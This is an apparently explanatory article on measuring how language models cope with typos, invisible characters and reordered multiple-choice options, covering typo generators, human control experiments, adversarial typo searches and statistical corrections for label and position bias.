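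Newer models can cope with other kinds of heavy damage. To try to stop people from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark. A person sees an ordinary question, but the model receives each letter as a separate token with noise in between. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

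| Invisible characters after each visible one | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| One | 88.5% | 57.5% |
| Three | 70.6% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most of the problems when three-quarters of its input was noise, while Qwen3-30B, which did just as well on clean text, failed almost completely. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction before the problem cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy with one invisible character from 57.5% to 22.3%. The human baseline in this test really is a drop of zero, because the question looks the same to people, so every point a model loses is due to syntactic brittleness.

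A later version of the study, presented at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, added numerous typos and shuffled letters. Many models kept "notable performance" even when shuffling had made nearly every word almost unreadable to humans. The same kind of model can therefore handle text that people can barely read, yet fail on text in which people notice no change. It makes little sense to call models more or less robust than people in general, without specifying the change.

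Direct comparisons on scrambled text are rarer. In *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words* (2024), models did almost as well as people on a character-reordering task but badly on most other tasks with individual letters. Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Scramble*, tested eight models on various kinds of scrambled text. The models were slightly less accurate and used more tokens and time per answer. That resembles the slower reading of Rayner's students, though the causes may differ. According to *Word Form Matters* (2025), people shift between a word's form and its context as the scrambling gets worse, while models rely mainly on form. GPT-4 did 0.2% to 2.2% better on scrambled versions of one set of yes-or-no questions, but differences that small could easily be chance.

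### Running a human control

Guesses about what people would do are often wrong. Tjuatja and colleagues cite Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick, who found that models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would not, but disproved this when they later tested people. Researchers can avoid this mistake by giving people the same questions, in the same variants, as the model.

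No participant should see two versions of the same question. Someone who has just read "What does metoprolol treat?" will have no trouble with "metoprlol" a minute later. To avoid this, Warrington and colleagues prepared four versions of each of their 80 sentences and gave each participant equal numbers of sentences in each version. For a test with 40 questions and one kind of typo, two groups are enough. One group gets questions 1 to 20 in their original form and 21 to 40 with typos, and the other group gets the reverse, so every participant and every question is tested in both conditions. People who wrote or checked the variants cannot take part.

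People and models should also get the same instructions. Warrington and colleagues told their readers that some letters might be mixed up and that they could probably guess the words. A model usually gets no such warning, so either both should get it or neither should. It also helps to include some items that nobody could understand. Warrington and colleagues added ten random strings, such as "eoynam", to the circling task, and participants circled nine of them on average. This showed that participants were paying attention and would admit when a word made no sense.

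Researchers need to record both accuracy and time, because people can trade one for the other. With unlimited time, people may work out every garbled word and lose no accuracy, but under a strict limit the same difficulty will appear as wrong answers. Researchers who measured only accuracy might conclude that the typos had no effect in the first case and were harmful in the second.

Since each person sees only one version, the experiment cannot show how often an individual would have flipped. It shows only how average accuracy on each question differs between the groups, so the fair comparison is with the change in the model's average accuracy. Comparing the model's flip rate with people's change in accuracy would make the model look worse than it is, because opposite flips cancel out in the average but both count toward the flip rate. Questions on which people disagree even in the original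 wording should be analyzed separately.

The smaller the difference a tester wants to detect, the more participants the test needs. In Colombia, the effect of option order was a drop from 44% to 41.7%. An 80% chance of detecting a drop that size at the 5% significance level would require roughly 7,300 answers to each version, or about 360 people in total answering 40 questions each, if the answers were independent of one another. A drop of 20 points from the same starting level would require only about 85 answers per version, so even a small group is enough to show whether a typo makes a question seriously harder for people.

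## Testing with typos and other character noise

When people mistype a word, they usually hit a wrong key, add a letter, leave one out, or type two letters in the wrong order. A program can make the same four changes (replace, insert, delete and transpose) at random, but the results often don't resemble real typos. Someone aiming for "g" is much more likely to hit "f" or "h" than "p". Letters often get swapped because one hand types ahead of the other, and people make more mistakes in long words than in short ones.

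In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built these habits into MulTypo, a program that adds typos to text in 12 languages. They used it to test 18 models that anyone can download.

### How MulTypo adds typos

The user sets a rate, such as 10%, and the program goes through these steps:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the rate and rounds the result. This is the number of typos to make.
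2. It draws a word at random, with longer words more likely. It skips one-letter words and any word that contains a number, in digits or spelled out.
3. It draws a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with even steps in between, because people rarely mistype the start of a word.
4. It draws an operation. Replacing, deleting and transposing each have a probability of 28.25%, and inserting has 15.25%. Wrong and extra letters come from the keys directly to the left and right. Two letters can change places only if different hands type them.
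5. It halves the word's weight, so that the next typo will probably fall elsewhere, and returns to step 2 until it has made enough typos.

In step 2, the chance of drawing a word *w* depends on the square root of its length |*w*|:

$$P(w) = \frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{v} \sqrt{|v|}}$$

Take this 20-word question:

> A baker packs 12 rolls in every box and fills 5 boxes before breakfast. How many rolls is that altogether?

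At a rate of 10%, it gets two typos. The program skips "A", "12" and "5", and the weights of the other 17 words add up to 36.29.

| Word | Weight | Chance of the first typo |
|---|---|---|
| altogether | 3.16 | 8.7% |
| breakfast | 3.00 | 8.3% |
| before | 2.45 | 6.7% |
| baker, packs, rolls (twice), every, fills, boxes | 2.24 each | 6.2% each |
| many, that | 2.00 each | 5.5% each |
| box, and, how | 1.73 each | 4.8% each |
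| in, is | 1.41 each | 3.9% each |

Suppose the program draws "breakfast". The weights of its nine positions add up to 1.2, and the sixth letter, "f", has a weight of 0.157, so its chance is about 13%. If the operation is "replace", the "f" becomes a "d" or a "g", giving, say, "breakgast". The weight of "breakfast" then drops from 3 to 1.5, and its chance of a second typo is only 4.3%. Suppose the next draw is "boxes", the letter "e" and the operation "delete". The result is:

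> A baker packs 12 rolls in every box and fills 5 boxs before breakgast. How many rolls is that altogether?

The answer is still 60. If the operation had been "transpose", it could have swapped the "o" and "x" in "boxes", but not the "x" and "e", because the left hand types both.

The downloadable version, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, can also use the keys above and below the correct one, and users can change the mix of operations. Two tests that use MulTypo may contain different kinds of typos, so testers should report their settings.

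Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge whether the typos in 30 sentences each looked natural. Half the sentences contained MulTypo's typos, and half contained random typos made with the same four operations but without regard to keyboard layout. In English, people found an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the random ones. People rated MulTypo's typos significantly more natural in 11 of the 12 languages. In Arabic, the random typos scored slightly higher, but the difference could be chance.

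These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The instructions cited errors "influenced by the keyboard layout" as an example of natural typos, which favored MulTypo. Most of the raters for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian were not native or near-native speakers. No one rated real typos, so there is no way to tell how they would compare with 10 out of 15.

### What the typos did to 18 models

Zhao and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each came in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions. They added typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70% to the test questions and to the three worked examples before each question, but not to the instructions.

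How much typos lowered accuracy depended heavily on the task. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence entails another, the Qwen models' scores barely changed at a 10% typo rate. On MGSM, a set of school-level math word problems in several languages, their accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos harm reasoning more than classification. But they cut off MGSM replies at 200 tokens, so some wrong answers may have been unfinished solutions.

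Judgments of entailment on XNLI were stable with a few typos but not with many, and the contrast with MGSM changes once guessing is taken into account. XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that understood nothing would still score about 33%. In a comparison on four languages, one Gemma model's XNLI score fell from 55.8% at a typo rate of 10% to 43.2% at 70%, while its MGSM score fell from 53.8% to 38.8%. The model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on XNLI, but only 28% of its score on MGSM, where guessing rarely works.

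Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. The table shows the loss at 10% for the instruction-tuned models, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Size made no clear difference to robustness in the Qwen family, and *LANTERN* (2026) also found no clear correlation between the two. Models that are accurate on clean text can still be sensitive to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. The exact ratio is unreliable because the comparison used only 500 requests and a single set of random typos. Other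 kinds of noise did less damage in the same study. Writing everything in lowercase had no measurable effect, removing punctuation had almost none, and swapping neighboring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average.

Instruction tuning raised scores but did not stop typos from lowering them. With a typo rate of 40%, the tuned Gemma models' scores on MGSM fell from about 48% to 33%, and in many cases tuned models lost at least as many points as base models. Because tuned models started with higher scores, they had more points to lose, so this is not good evidence that tuning makes models more brittle. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not help with typos.

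English scores held up well. At 10% noise, Gemma's English score rose by 2.0%, while OLMo's fell by 3.0% and Qwen's by 5.6%. Losses ranged from 4.7% to 15.8% in Russian and from 5.9% to 17.5% in Bengali. However, the Qwen family lost less in French, German and Russian than in English. The sets of tests also differed between languages, which may account for some of the variation.

MulTypo does not cover languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where software converts keystrokes into characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) imitated this conversion in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*. A person who types "nosetu" instead of "noseru" gets the characters for "phrase" instead of "place on", so one wrong key can replace a whole word. Wrong and swapped keys consistently lowered the accuracy of the 11 models they tested. Choosing the wrong one of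 several words that sound alike had relatively little effect, even though it also puts a wrong word into the question.

### Realistic and random typos

Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo with random typos and with real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history. The table shows one Gemma model's accuracy on MGSM, averaged over English, French, German and Hindi.

| Rate | Random typos | Wikipedia mistakes | MulTypo |
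|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 16.4% | 38.8% |

The model coped better with both realistic kinds of typo than with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have seen similar mistakes in their training data. If that were the whole explanation, the model should have done best with the Wikipedia mistakes, which real people made, but it did better with MulTypo's. Some of the Wikipedia mistakes swap one word for another with a different meaning, which would make them harder. MulTypo is also designed to leave first letters and numbers unchanged, which makes its typos easier to handle. If the random typos changed numbers, some of the gap on MGSM comes from word problems that no longer had the right numbers in them.

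Older tests that replaced letters at random, including the survey experiment by Tjuatja and colleagues, therefore probably exaggerate the harm from ordinary typos. The exaggeration would be large for arithmetic and small for some other tasks. At a typo rate of 10%, the three methods gave scores within two points of one another on XNLI and translation. MulTypo may understate the harm, particularly at high rates. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) sensibly tests both imitations of users' spelling mistakes and uniformly random errors, so readers can see how much the type of typo matters.

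### Average-case and worst-case typos

All of these tests measure the average effect of typos, which tells a company how much accuracy its careless typists will lose. A different kind of test searches for the typo that does the most damage, and so tells the company whether someone could make the model fail on purpose. For one question, let *p(t)* be the probability that a person makes typo *t*, and let *a(t)* be 1 if the model then answers correctly and 0 if it does not. The two measures are:

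$$\text{average case} = \sum_t p(t)\,a(t) \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \min_t a(t)$$

If 200 typos are equally likely and 4 of them cause a wrong answer, the model's average accuracy is 98% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%, and both figures are correct.

In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a program to search for harmful typos. The program used the model's internal calculations to find the words that most influenced its output. It then tried a batch of typos in those words, such as hitting a neighboring key, doubling or dropping a letter, or adding a space. It kept the typo that most increased the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." and repeated the process for each further edit.

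On GSM8K, one such edit lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight lowered it to 19.2%. Four edits chosen by the search lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 11.9 points across three tests, while four random typos lowered it by only 2.6. The 11.9-point drop therefore overstates the effect of ordinary typing more than fourfold. Typos found using one model also lowered the accuracy of others. Those found with Mistral-7B lowered the accuracy of Vicuna-33B, a larger model, by 9.7 points, compared with 0.6 for random typos.

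The same typos hardly affected GPT-4, whose accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems fell from 88% to 84% with four edits. Gan and colleagues took this as a sign of human-level comprehension. *Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) gives that view some support, since it found that GPT-4 was at least as good as people at restoring deliberately misspelled words. But Gan and colleagues had searched for the typos on Mistral-7B, so their result doesn't show how well GPT-4 would handle typos chosen for it.

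High confidence does not protect a model against a deliberately chosen typo. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that choose among options supplied by other software and give each a probability. A single typo could overturn a decision even when the model had given it a probability of 0.9999. Such typos matter most where someone gains from a failure, for example by getting a message past a fraud filter. For a homework helper, the average effect of typos is usually more relevant.

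### How the tester's choices affect the result

A 10% typo rate leaves nine words in ten intact if it applies to words, but gives a five-letter word a 41% chance of at least one typo if it applies to characters. At 10%, MulTypo rounds the number of typos in a four-word question down to zero, which makes a model look more robust than it is. Mibayashi and Ohshima put at least one typo in every question, which avoids this problem but gives short questions more typos than the stated rate implies.

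Published tests often use more typos than most messages contain. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of legal questions. Some models did not get steadily worse as the typos increased, so testing at a single rate can give a misleading comparison. Results at a low rate, such as 5% or 10%, better estimate what users experience, and higher rates are useful as a stress test. Each question also needs several random variants, because the result for a single variant depends on which words get typos. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) used five.

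Typos matter much more in some parts of a prompt than in others. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped letters in word problems that contained irrelevant sentences, either in the relevant text or in an irrelevant passage of equal length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the relevant text and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant passage. Spreading typos over a long prompt full of background material can therefore hide a real weakness.

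Typos in instructions and answer markers cause a different problem. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, found that noise such as an extra space after "Answer:" cut a small Gemma model's accuracy on a commonsense test from 43% to 0%. Accuracy returned to over 40% when they told the model which outputs were possible and restricted it to permitted tokens. A model that had only lost its knowledge would still guess some answers correctly, so the noise probably disrupted the format of Gemma's replies, and exact-match scoring counts misformatted replies as wrong. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) avoids the problem by adding typos only to the question text and leaving the system prompt and answer markers clean.

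MulTypo's test included typos in the answer options, which make the task even harder. These typos are realistic if a user types the whole question, but not if software supplies the options.

Zhu and colleagues did not exclude numbers from the character swaps. On GSM8K problems that the models had solved in their original form, swapping letters or digits led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when the swap changed a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Many of the wrong answers in the first group may be sensible replies to a changed question, since swapping the digits of 48 gives 84. The 33% rate, which is still high, is therefore a better measure of brittleness.

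MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged but can alter negations and units, for example by turning "not" into "nor" or "mg" into "mh". Typos are also risky when they produce another real word. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes a one-letter typo that turned the word for fasting into the word for hunter. When a question about the physical benefits of fasting contained this typo, an earlier version of the model explained the benefits of hunting. The final version no longer had this weakness.

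Protecting too many words from typos also distorts the result. If a program leaves all stop words alone but makes the same number of typos, more of the typos land on content words, which makes the test harder even though the stated typo rate is the same.

### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should give them a chance to work out a garbled word. Zhu and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. They used 100 questions from each of four tests and changed one letter in 10% of the words.

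| GPT-5.4 | Clean text | Neighboring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| With reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Reasoning seems to have increased the losses, but the evidence is weak. With 400 questions, the 5.7-point gap under neighboring-key typos is only just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. On GSM8K, swaps lowered the reasoning version's accuracy from 96% to 73%, but damaged numbers may account for part of that drop. Romanou and colleagues found instead that step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses under several kinds of word-level noise. It is too early to conclude that reasoning makes models more brittle, but it clearly does not make typos harmless. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

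There is less evidence on agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested them with a wider range of noise than typos. Reasoning models were less robust than other models in most settings. They often failed to filter out the noise and made up explanations for it. An agent can act on such an explanation before anyone notices the mistake.

Testing agents properly requires whole conversations, because a user may mistype every message. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a language model to simulate a careless typist who misspells about one word in five and never corrects the mistakes. This is convenient, but the typos depend on how the model imitates careless typing. A tester who wants to control the typo rate and keep important words intact can have the simulator write clean messages,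 then add typos with a program such as MulTypo.

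## Testing with reordered options and changed labels

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question leaves every word intact, so misspellings cannot explain a changed answer. The model may favor certain labels or certain places in the list, and an ordinary shuffle cannot separate these two preferences. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering over research papers, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly. D was also the last option, so the counts fit a preference for the letter D and a preference for the last place equally well.

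Shuffling the options more times does not distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position if the labels stay in the order A, B, C, D. The first option is always labelled A, so a model that always picks "A" and a model that always picks the first option will give identical replies to every shuffled version.

### Separating the label from the position

To tell the two apart, a tester has to vary an option's text, position and label independently. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unveiling Selection Biases* by reversing different parts of the list. The table applies their changes to the question "Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature?" The last three rows show what three imaginary models would choose.

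| | Original | Labels reversed | Options reversed with their labels | Texts reversed under fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | A. mercury | D. mercury | D. tin | A. tin |
| Second place | B. iron | C. iron | C. copper | B. copper |
| Third place | C. copper | B. copper | B. iron | C. iron |
| Fourth place | D. tin | A. tin | A. mercury | D. mercury |
| **Model that knows the answer** | mercury | mercury | mercury | mercury |
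| **Model that always picks the first place** | mercury | mercury | tin | tin |
| **Model that always picks "A"** | mercury | tin | mercury | tin |

The last column shows the ordinary shuffle, where both faulty models switch to tin. Reversing only the labels identifies the model that always picks "A", while moving the options together with their labels identifies the one that always picks the first option listed.

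Real models combine some knowledge with weaker preferences, so one reversal per question is rarely enough. Sixteen prompts can put the right answer in every combination of four places and four labels. The tester moves the texts down the list by zero, one, two or three places, wrapping the last ones to the top, and for each arrangement does the same with the labels. Averaging accuracy over the labels then shows the effect of place, and vice versa. A model that always replied "A" would score 25% in every place, but 100% when the right answer was labelled A and 0% otherwise.

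A drawback of changing the labels is that a list running D, C, B, A looks odd. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 63.9% with shuffled letters, so some changed answers may be due to the unusual format. Removing the labels avoids this, but then the model has to reply with the text of an option, which also changes the test.

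### All 24 orders or only four

Four options can be arranged in 24 orders. Most testers use only the four cyclic shifts, in which the last option moves to the top each time: ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA (the letters stand for the options' texts, not their labels). For the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, that means about 56,000 prompts instead of 337,000. With ten options, there are ten shifts but more than 3.6 million orders.

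The shifts put every option in every place once, which is enough to cancel a constant preference for a place or a letter. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) asked a compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. It answered "A" under all four shifts. But when they averaged the probabilities it gave each item across the shifts, "flashlights and extra batteries" came first with 0.38, against 0.24 for the runner-up, so the preference for A had hidden some knowledge of the answer.

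Cyclic shifts hardly change which options are next to each other. B comes directly after A in three of the four lists, and A never comes directly after C. The arrangement of the options can matter even when the right answer stays in place. In an example from *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model that reads images switched its answer from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny when only the other options moved.

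Khan and colleagues measured how much of the effect of option order remains after averaging over the four shifts, by comparing the results with those from the four shifts of the reversed list. With a single order from each set, the uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B chose different options 42% of the time. After averaging within each set, the answers still differed on 19% of questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 28% and 15%. Averaging over the four shifts therefore removed only about half of the effect of order in these models.

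*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), another test of models that read images, uses a better set of four orders, ABCD, BDAC, DCBA and CADB. Like the cyclic orders, these put every option in every place once, but they also put each option directly after every other option exactly once, without adding any test runs. The benefit may be small, since Zheng and colleagues found that other balanced sets of orders corrected a preference about as well as the cyclic one.

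Running all 24 orders is worthwhile when the tester wants to know whether any order makes the model fail. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) point out in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that the four shifts give only a lower bound on the share of questions whose answer changes across all 24 orders. A sensible compromise is to use four orders for the whole test and all 24 for a few hundred questions. Options such as "all of the above" need separate treatment because moving them can change their meaning.

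### Three measures and a small example

The table shows invented results for five questions, each asked under the four cyclic shifts of the options with the letters fixed. Each cell gives the model's reply, in bold if correct.

| Question | Right answer at A | Right answer at B | Right answer at C | Right answer at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **A** | **B** | **C** | **D** |
| 2 | **A** | A | A | A |
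| 3 | B | **B** | **C** | **D** |
| 4 | **A** | **B** | A | B |
| 5 | B | C | D | A |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The bottom row gives the accuracy for each position of the right answer. The average is 50%, and the gap between the best and worst positions is 20 percentage points.

The spread of recall summarizes the same differences in one number. The recall of a label is the share of questions with that right answer for which the model gives it. If *R<sub>i</sub>* is the recall of label *i*, *R̄* the average recall and *n* the number of labels, the spread is the standard deviation:

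$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i-\bar{R}\right)^2}$$

Here the recalls are 60%, 60%, 40% and 40%. Each is 10 points from the average, so the spread is 10 points. Because each letter stayed in the same position, the recall of A is also the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is listed first, and we cannot tell from the spread whether the letter or the position is responsible. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced this measure, normally computed it from a single order. With a single order, each label is the correct answer to a different set of questions, so one label may have a low recall only because its questions happen to be harder.

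Strict accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right under every shift. Only question 1 meets this standard, so strict accuracy is 20%, far below the average of 50%. In *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) recommend ranking models by a measure of this kind, which they call consistent accuracy.

The spread and strict accuracy can disagree, because a model may often change its answer without favoring any letter. Ok and colleagues worked out how the two problems combine. Under balanced orders, a question whose chosen option never changes contributes equally to every letter, even if the choice is wrong, as in question 5. Any lean toward a letter must therefore come from the questions whose answers change:

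$$\text{lean of all replies} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{lean of the changing replies}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions for which the chosen option changes, and a lean is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. In the example, questions 2, 3 and 4 change, so the flip rate is 60%. The 12 replies to those questions contain 6 As, 4 Bs, 1 C and 1 D, which gives a lean of 17.7 points. All 20 replies contain 8 As, 6 Bs, 3 Cs and 3 Ds, which gives a lean of 10.6 points, equal to the flip rate times the first lean (0.6 × 17.7). Another model could have the same overall lean of 10.6 points with far fewer changes if nearly all of its changing replies were A.

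### The first studies and their bounds

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reported some of the largest effects in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They ran GPT-4 and an older model, InstructGPT, on five tests. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with the options in their original order, and the lowest and highest accuracy they could produce by reordering them.

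| Test | Original order | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 84.3% | 71.7% | 94.6% |
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2% | 97.3% |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0% | 80.0% |
| High school chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3% | 90.1% |
| Professional law | 66.1% | 53.4% | 78.2% |

InstructGPT's accuracy on logical deduction ranged from 24.6% to 98.7%. These numbers are easy to misread, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka knew the right answers and picked the worst or best order separately for each question. If *a<sub>q</sub>(π)* is 1 when the model answers question *q* correctly in order *π* and 0 when it does not, then over *N* questions

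$$\text{lowest} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \min_{\pi} a_q(\pi) \qquad\qquad \text{highest} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \max_{\pi} a_q(\pi)$$

The lowest and highest figures are bounds. In the invented example they are 20% and 80%, but moving every right answer to the same letter always gives a figure between 40% and 60%. A user who asked GPT-4 the algebra questions in arbitrary orders would see a figure much closer to 57% than to the bounds of 27% and 80%.

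Chance alone can also push the bounds far apart. A model that guessed at random among four options, with no preference for any position, would be right in at least one of the 24 possible orders on 99.9% of questions, and in all 24 on almost none. The lower bound is still useful as a strict measure of accuracy.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that order matters mainly when a model is uncertain between two or three options and its bias toward certain positions determines which one it picks. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not solve the problem.

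### Label preference and its correction

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models and measured how accuracy changed when they moved the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. Llama-30B's accuracy was 53.1% with the answers in their original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A, and 41.2% with every right answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C. So if one letter is right more often than the others, the test favors some models over others.

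To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write out its chosen option. The spread of recall on MMLU fell from 5.5 points to 1.0. Keeping the letters but shuffling them among the positions only reduced it to 5.1. They concluded that models mainly prefer certain letters and have weaker, less regular preferences for certain positions. But removing the letters also changed the form of the reply, which may explain part of the improvement. Several other models, including Llama-30B, still showed a clear preference without letters. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly did not help.

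Training is one possible source of label preferences. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models on questions with two options and tested them on questions with ten. The models' answers clustered on A and B. After training on ten-option questions, models spread their answers almost evenly.

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability a model gives a letter depends on a fixed preference for that letter, the prior, and on how far the model believes the text behind it:

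$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{text behind the letter})$$

To estimate the prior, PriDe asks a question under all *n* cyclic shifts and averages the logarithms of each letter's probabilities. Every text stands behind every letter once, so the beliefs add the same amount to each letter's average and cancel out when the results are scaled to add up to 1:

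$$P_{\text{prior}}(i) = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\log P_s(i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\log P_s(j)\right)}$$

where *P<sub>s</sub>(i)* is the probability of letter *i* under shift *s*.

In the question about the whale and the shark, suppose the model gives A 90% and B 10% when the whale is at A, but gives each letter 50% when the whale is at B. The calculation gives √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 for A and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22 for B. Scaled to add up to 1, the prior is 75% for A and 25% for B. If the model then gives A 60% and B 40% on a new question, dividing by the prior gives 0.8 and 1.6, or 33% and 67% after scaling, so the corrected answer is B.

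PriDe estimates the prior on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and needs only one prompt for each of the rest. With four options, that takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 prompts per question, compared with 4 for a full set of shifts. The method relies on the preference being similar across questions. It also doesn't separate a preference for a label from a preference for a position, so it can correct a preference without showing which of the two is responsible.

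PriDe makes scores fairer but does little to stop individual answers from changing with the order of the options. Ok and colleagues compared this kind of correction with a method from Wei and colleagues, which asks each question in one order and its reverse and multiplies each option's two probabilities. Across 41 open models and 12 tests, both methods roughly halved the differences in accuracy between letters. Multiplying also reduced the number of questions whose answers changed with the order by about a third, while dividing by the prior reduced it by almost nothing. But some of the answers that multiplying stabilized were wrong.

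### Labels or places?

Wei and colleagues applied their three reversals to six models and counted how often each reversal changed the chosen option. On MMLU, Gemini Pro changed its choice for 19.0% of questions when only the labels changed, 32.1% when the options moved with their labels, and 36.3% when the texts moved under fixed labels. Gemini Pro, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to labels in 17 of 18 combinations of model and test. The three Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern, although on one science test the smallest chose A 57% of the time and never chose D.

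This does not necessarily contradict Zheng and colleagues, who measured how unevenly accuracy was spread across the option letters, whereas Wei and colleagues counted changed answers. A preference for certain letters could cause most of the unevenness even if the order of the options caused most of the changes. The two studies also used different versions of GPT-3.5.

Later evidence suggests that an option's position matters even without a label preference. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that order still affected several image-reading models after the labels were removed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models the options of legal questions without the questions themselves, moved the correct answer through each position, and tried different labels. A Claude Sonnet model favored the last position, and changing the labels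 affected only how strongly it did so. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, still lists the cause as disputed. The cause probably differs between models, so a tester who needs to know it should vary labels and positions separately.

### Identical labels and full-text answers

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, put a dash in front of every option and told the model to repeat the full text of its choice. A small program then matched the reply to the option closest in meaning. This method needs one prompt per question and no access to the model's probabilities.

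Nowak and colleagues also tested whether models pick up patterns in the answers to the worked examples that begin many tests, a problem that earlier studies had largely missed. They made 1,000 questions and sets of four options out of random words and marked one option in each set as right. Each prompt began with five examples, and when the researchers moved the right answer to a given letter, they moved it to the same letter in the examples. Nobody can answer such questions, so accuracy should be about 25% unless the model picks up the pattern in the examples.

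With ordinary letters as labels, gpt-oss-20b scored 92–97% on this nonsense task, and its written reasoning explicitly mentioned the answers in the examples. Gemma 3 27B used the pattern less and scored 33–62%. When dashes replaced the letters and the models had to answer with the full text of an option, the ranges fell to 49–63% for gpt-oss-20b and 19–40% for Gemma. Requiring the full text helped more than replacing the letters.

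Following such a pattern is a reasonable strategy when a question has no meaning, but it also inflates scores on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 64% with the original arrangement and up to 94% when the right answer had the same letter in the examples and the question. When dashes replaced the letters and the model answered with the full text of an option, its scores stayed between 73% and 75%.

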